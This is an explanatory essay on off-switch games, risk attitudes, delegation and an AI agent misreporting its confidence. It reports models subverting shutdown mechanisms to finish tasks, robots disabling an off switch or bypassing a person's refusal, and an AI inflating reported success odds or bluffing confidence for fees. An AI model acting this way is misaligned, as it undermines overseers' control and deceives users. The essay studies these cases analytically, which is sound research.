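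The result depends on the link between the person's choice and U. If she pressed the switch at random, waiting would give a mixture of U and 0, which is never better than choosing the better of the two. Being switched off would also give the robot no information about its action.

### When nobody knows how the action will turn out

Often the person doesn't know U either, as with an investment or an untested treatment. Suppose she and the machine both know that the action gains 10 with probability 0.6 and loses 8 with probability 0.4, but neither can see which will happen. (This example is invented and comes from none of the papers.) The average is still 2.8. The person has exponential utility with a coefficient of 0.1, which amounts to the entropic risk measure applied to gains, so she values the gamble at

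−(1/0.1)·log(0.6·e⁻¹ + 0.4·e⁰·⁸) ≈ −1.05.

She would rather have nothing, so she stops the machine if it asks.

| What the machine maximises | Act | Wait, and she stops it | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Her average payoff | 2.8 | 0 | act |
| Her own valuation of the gamble | −1.05 | 0 | wait |

Both machines aim to benefit her and both have the right odds. The first one bypasses her because it doesn't share her risk attitude.

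If the second machine were sure of her attitude to risk, it could switch itself off with the same result as waiting. If it is unsure, waiting is strictly better. When half of all users are risk-neutral and half are like her, waiting averages 1.4 on the users' own scales, acting averages 0.87 and switching off gives 0. As in Capponi and colleagues' game, this machine judges each outcome by the person's own risk measure. Her valuation of the gamble therefore replaces U, and waiting gives each type of person the larger of their own valuation and 0.

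Being unsure of the person's attitude to risk makes no difference to the machine that maximises average payoff. Waiting gains it nothing if she is risk-neutral and allows the action, and loses it 2.8 if she is risk-averse and refuses. In the original game, uncertainty about what the person wants gives the robot a reason to ask her, but here it doesn't because the machine's objective leaves out her attitude to risk.

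The machine should still defer to the person if she has good enough information. Suppose she can see the outcome in advance on a share k of occasions and refuses the gamble on the rest, and the machine can't tell which kind of occasion it is facing. Waiting then yields 6k on average, which is more than the 2.8 from acting if k is above about 47%.

In the opposite mismatch, a machine that applied its own coefficient of 0.1 on behalf of a risk-neutral person would switch itself off without letting her decide, because she would accept a gamble that it scores at −1.05. She would lose an average of 2.8 as a result.

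### People who make mistakes

People also block good actions and allow bad ones by mistake. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues argue that an automated car taking a toddler to preschool alone should not give the child an off switch. For less extreme cases, they use the noisily rational model that Kwon and colleagues later tested, in which a person allows the action with probability 1/(1 + exp(−U/β)). A larger β means more mistakes, mostly when little is at stake.

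In the first example, where she can see whether the action is worth 10 or −8, waiting yields 4.7 on average when β is 5. Acting becomes better once β exceeds about 14.8. At that point she would block the gain of 10 about a third of the time and allow the loss of 8 slightly more often.

When the robot's belief about U follows a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², the advantage of waiting over the robot's next best choice is

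σ²·E[π′(U)] − |μ|·Pr(C).

Here π(U) is the probability that she allows the action, π′ is how quickly that probability rises with U, and C is the event that she overrules the robot's best guess. The first term is larger when the robot is more uncertain and when her choices respond more strongly to U. The second term is what the robot would lose if she overruled it at random.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show that, in a version of the game where the robot first receives a noisy signal of U, the person gains most when the robot is exactly as uncertain as the evidence warrants. A designer could make the robot defer by exaggerating its uncertainty, but the person would then gain less, and this loss is larger when the robot has more actions to choose from. The researchers also note that in their game the robot can learn about U only from her response. If it had another source, it might disable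 the switch, consult that source and then decide for itself.

Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*, drop the normal distribution and the particular model of noise. They treat a fallible person as a rational player who sometimes has the opposite goal. This sounds odd, but with only two options, making a mistake and choosing the worse option are the same thing. The average payoff from waiting is then

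p⁺r⁺e⁺ + p⁻(1 − r⁻)e⁻,

where p⁺ and p⁻ are the probabilities that the action is good or bad, e⁺ and e⁻ are its average payoffs in those cases, and r⁺ and r⁻ are the probabilities that she judges it correctly. (The theorem as printed has r⁻ in place of 1 − r⁻, but the proof gives the version above.) Acting is better than waiting if the gains she would wrongly block outweigh the losses she would rightly stop. In the example, a person who is equally reliable in both cases must be right more than 65% of the time for the robot to prefer waiting to acting.

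A machine using this calculation treats a cautious person as a confused one. The woman who refuses every unresolved gamble blocks all the good outcomes and all the bad ones, so r⁺ is 0 and r⁻ is 1. A risk-neutral machine would weigh 6 in lost gains against 3.2 in avoided losses and act without asking her, although she made no mistake by her own standard.

The formula also requires that her mistakes be unrelated to the size of the stakes, a condition that Wängberg and colleagues don't state. Suppose a good action is worth 1 or 19 with equal probability, and she wrongly blocks only the small gain. By the formula, waiting is worth half the average gain of 10, or 5, but it is actually worth 9.5. The noisily rational person also makes more mistakes when the stakes are small, so the formula would make a robot too reluctant to ask her.

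### Learning from what people say they prefer

In these games, the robot's belief about the person is given. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) adds a step in which the robot learns about her. She sends the robot a list of her choices between pairs of options, and it uses the list to estimate her utility. The robot then proposes a new option to replace her current one. It can adopt the new option at once, do nothing, or let her decide. She can't perfectly distinguish options of similar value, so her choice between them is partly random.

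| | Robot is certain of her utility | Robot is uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Person always picks the better option | Deferring is never worse | Deferring is always best |
| Person sometimes errs | Deferring is never best | Deferring may be best |

If the person can err, deferring makes sense only for a robot that is uncertain. A robot that is certain but wrong also has no reason to defer, which is the dangerous case. Benavoli and colleagues simulated 1,000 people who each sent 30 noisy choices. A robot that used a single best guess never deferred, while three methods that tracked uncertainty made similar decisions to one another. They also show that if each message carries a penalty, a robot that is certain never defers, even to a perfectly rational person. Someone who wants to keep control should therefore avoid penalising an assistant for asking.

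The robot in this model learns a utility for whole options, including uncertain ones, so its estimate can reflect the person's attitude to risk. It then averages over what it still doesn't know about her, which makes it neutral towards human-driven risk.

Benavoli and colleagues also prove that the person has no reason to lie, because the robot maximises her payoff. They note an exception for someone who knows in advance that she will choose wrongly. Their proof doesn't cover a machine whose attitude to risk differs from hers. If the machine in the unresolved gamble maximises her average payoff, the cautious person does better by claiming that a gain of 10 is worth only 5 to her. The average then appears to be −0.2, and the machine doesn't take the gamble.

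The follow-up, *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025), considers a person who can't rank some options because she has more than one goal. Suppose a new option would gain her 4 in money and lose her 2 in safety. If she gives money a weight of w and safety a weight of 1 − w, the option changes her total by 6w − 2, which is an improvement when w is above one third. If her w averages 0.4 but varies from day to day, she will usually accept the option and sometimes refuse it. A robot that is certain of the average weight calculates an improvement of 6 × 0.4 − 2 = 0.4 and treats her refusals as errors, so it goes ahead without asking.

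Developers create this problem when they train language models on forced choices between two answers. Benavoli and colleagues show that if people can answer "incomparable" instead, a rational person no longer looks irrational, and deferring to her is again never worse than the alternatives. The same idea might apply to someone who is unsure how cautious to be. She would value the unresolved gamble at about 0.8 with a coefficient of 0.05 but at −1.05 with a coefficient of 0.1, so she might reasonably decline to rank it against doing nothing.

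The paper also proposes a stricter rule for shutdown, which ranks obedience above all task value and lets task value decide only between equally obedient options. A designer could instead reward a robot for obeying a shutdown instruction, but the value of unfinished tasks adds up and can exceed any fixed reward. Benavoli and colleagues motivate the rule with an experiment in which Grok 4, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes subverted a shutdown mechanism to finish their tasks. Absolute priority suits clear instructions whose consequences people can prepare for, but it works badly for rules that any action might break by chance. For example, a car that put "never kill" above everything else could not drive at all, because driving always carries some risk of killing someone.

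### When should a person delegate?

A person can also choose whether to hand a decision over to the machine. In *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment*, Herrmann, Qian and colleagues (2025) ask when an AI system is good enough to take over a decision, given its accuracy, its values and its reach (the options available to it).

Herrmann and colleagues begin with universal delegation, in which a person would hand any decision to the AI. Dorst and colleagues proved earlier that if she and the AI have the same values, this requires *total trust*, which means that whenever she learns the AI expects some quantity to be at least t, she must also expect it to be at least t. Herrmann and colleagues prove a stricter condition for the case where values may differ. Once she learned the AI's beliefs and values, she would have to agree with its ranking of actions. A risk-averse person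 therefore can't delegate universally to a risk-neutral AI that is ever unsure of the outcome, because they would rank some gambles differently. If the AI always knew the outcome, it would face no gambles, and their different risk attitudes would not matter.

Delegating a particular kind of decision requires much less. Suppose a risk-neutral AI can foresee the outcome of the gamble described above some of the time, and accepts it blindly otherwise. The person with a coefficient of 0.1 would never take the gamble herself. By her own valuation, she should still delegate if the AI can foresee the outcome more than about 23% of the time, because the losses it avoids make up for its taking risks she would have refused.

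Delegation can also be worthwhile when the other agent has access to better options. In one of Herrmann and colleagues' examples, Alice and Bob have the same beliefs and values, and open a box only if its average payoff isn't negative. Alice has access to three boxes and averages 0.67 per box. Bob has access to the same three and two better ones, and averages 1.9. Alice would therefore gain by delegating to Bob even if he kept some of the difference. The paper's own score also counts missed gains as losses, which changes the size of the advantage but still favours delegation. Delegating to an AI can be a worse choice, however, if the AI has access to much worse options.

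Herrmann and colleagues assume that both parties maximise expected utility, which allows for exponential risk aversion but excludes CVaR and worst-case planning. Risk attitudes differ in only one of their examples, and that example is flawed. Alice is risk-neutral, Bob is supposed to be risk-averse, and they say his caution benefits her. But Bob's utility function makes him risk-averse about gains and risk-seeking about losses, so he opens a box that loses $25 on average. Alice also pays him a $50 fee for decisions that are worth at most about $23 to her. The theorems do not depend on this example.

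### An assistant that earns money by being chosen

A person's power to refuse protects her only if she has accurate information. In the unresolved gamble, the cautious person would approve the action if she thought the chance of gaining 10 was above 66%. A machine that maximised her average payoff would therefore have a reason to report 70% instead of the true 60%, even if it gained nothing itself.

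Arghal, Sarkar and Saeedi Bidokhti (2026), in *The Confidence Game*, study a more familiar motive for misreporting. A user can do a task herself, which takes effort e and always succeeds, or pay an AI agent a fee c, smaller than e, to attempt it. Success is worth r. The agent privately learns whether the task is easy or hard for it, then reports high or low confidence. Some agents are honest, while others are strategic and maximise their fees, which they receive even if they fail. The user doesn't know whether the agent is honest or how able it is, and she sees how well it performs only when she delegates.

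A risk-neutral user delegates if she thinks the probability of success is above 1 − (e − c)/r. With r = 10, e = 4 and c = 1, that threshold is 70%.

Arghal and colleagues solve the game for two periods and prove that honest reporting by strategic agents is not an equilibrium. If the user expected every report to be honest, she would attribute a failure after a high-confidence report to bad luck, so a strategic agent could claim high confidence on a hard task without damaging its reputation. In the final period, all strategic agents report high confidence whenever their reports affect the user's choice.

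In the first period, a strategic agent must also consider the next fee. If the user delegates only after high reports, the agent's behaviour depends on how much she trusts it.

| What happens to her trust after a bluff | Strategic agent's report on a hard task |
|---|---|
| It survives even a failure | Always high |
| It survives a success but not a failure | Always high if the agent is short-sighted enough, otherwise sometimes high |
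| She loses it either way | Always high if the current fee counts for more than the next, otherwise sometimes high |

For the middle row, let δ be the weight on the current fee, 1 − δ the weight on the next, and q the chance of success on a hard task. An agent that reports low gives up the current fee but secures the next, which is worth 1 − δ. An agent that bluffs earns the current fee but keeps the next only if the task succeeds, which is worth δ + (1 − δ)q. With q at 15%, bluffing is better when δ is above about 0.46. A more patient agent bluffs only some of the time, and does so more often when the user trusts it more.

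An agent may also understate its confidence, because the user never sees it fail at a task she keeps for herself. In equilibrium, this happens only if the user believes honest agents are in the minority.

Arghal and colleagues tested how a language model behaves in the agent's position. They told it its true chance of success, so that any misreporting came from the incentives and not from poor self-knowledge. Across 100 combinations of user beliefs and discount factors, the model claimed high confidence on 56% of hard tasks and 98% of easy ones. It bluffed 72% of the time in the states where the theory predicts that it should always bluff.

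This restraint seems to come from the model underestimating how much the user trusted it, rather than from risk aversion. When the user was certain to accept a high report, the model put the chance of acceptance at 68% on average. It also forecast less than half of the next fee in cases where that fee was guaranteed. In 95% of the cases where its two forecasts differed, it chose the report with the higher payoff by those forecasts.

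The distortion persisted when the model answered real mathematics questions and had to judge its own accuracy. When asked directly, it reported an average confidence of 82% and got 73% right. The game widened the gap between confidence and accuracy from about 10 percentage points to 19. The model's confidence also became a worse guide to which answers were correct. When it reported at least 90% confidence, it was right 87% of the time outside the game and 74% of the time within it.

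Arghal and colleagues calculate that a user who took the agent's reports in the first experiment at face value would lose 68% of what she could have gained from an honest agent. About 71% of that loss comes from information that the reports no longer contain, so she could not recover it even if she knew exactly how the agent misreports. These figures come from one language model, and the user's losses were calculated rather than observed in real people. They show how a model can respond to a financial motive, but not how often deployed assistants have one.

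Both parties in the Confidence Game maximise average payoffs. Adding a risk-averse user is simple, because she makes one yes-or-no choice at a time. With exponential utility and a coefficient of 0.1, the user in the example above would need an 80% chance of success instead of 70%, and the equilibrium results would carry over with the new threshold. Suppose the agent succeeds on 90% of easy tasks and 30% of hard ones. A risk-neutral user accepts high reports as long as at least two come from easy tasks for every one that comes from a hard task. The risk-averse user needs a ratio of nearly five to one, so she would turn away some agents that a risk-neutral user would hire.
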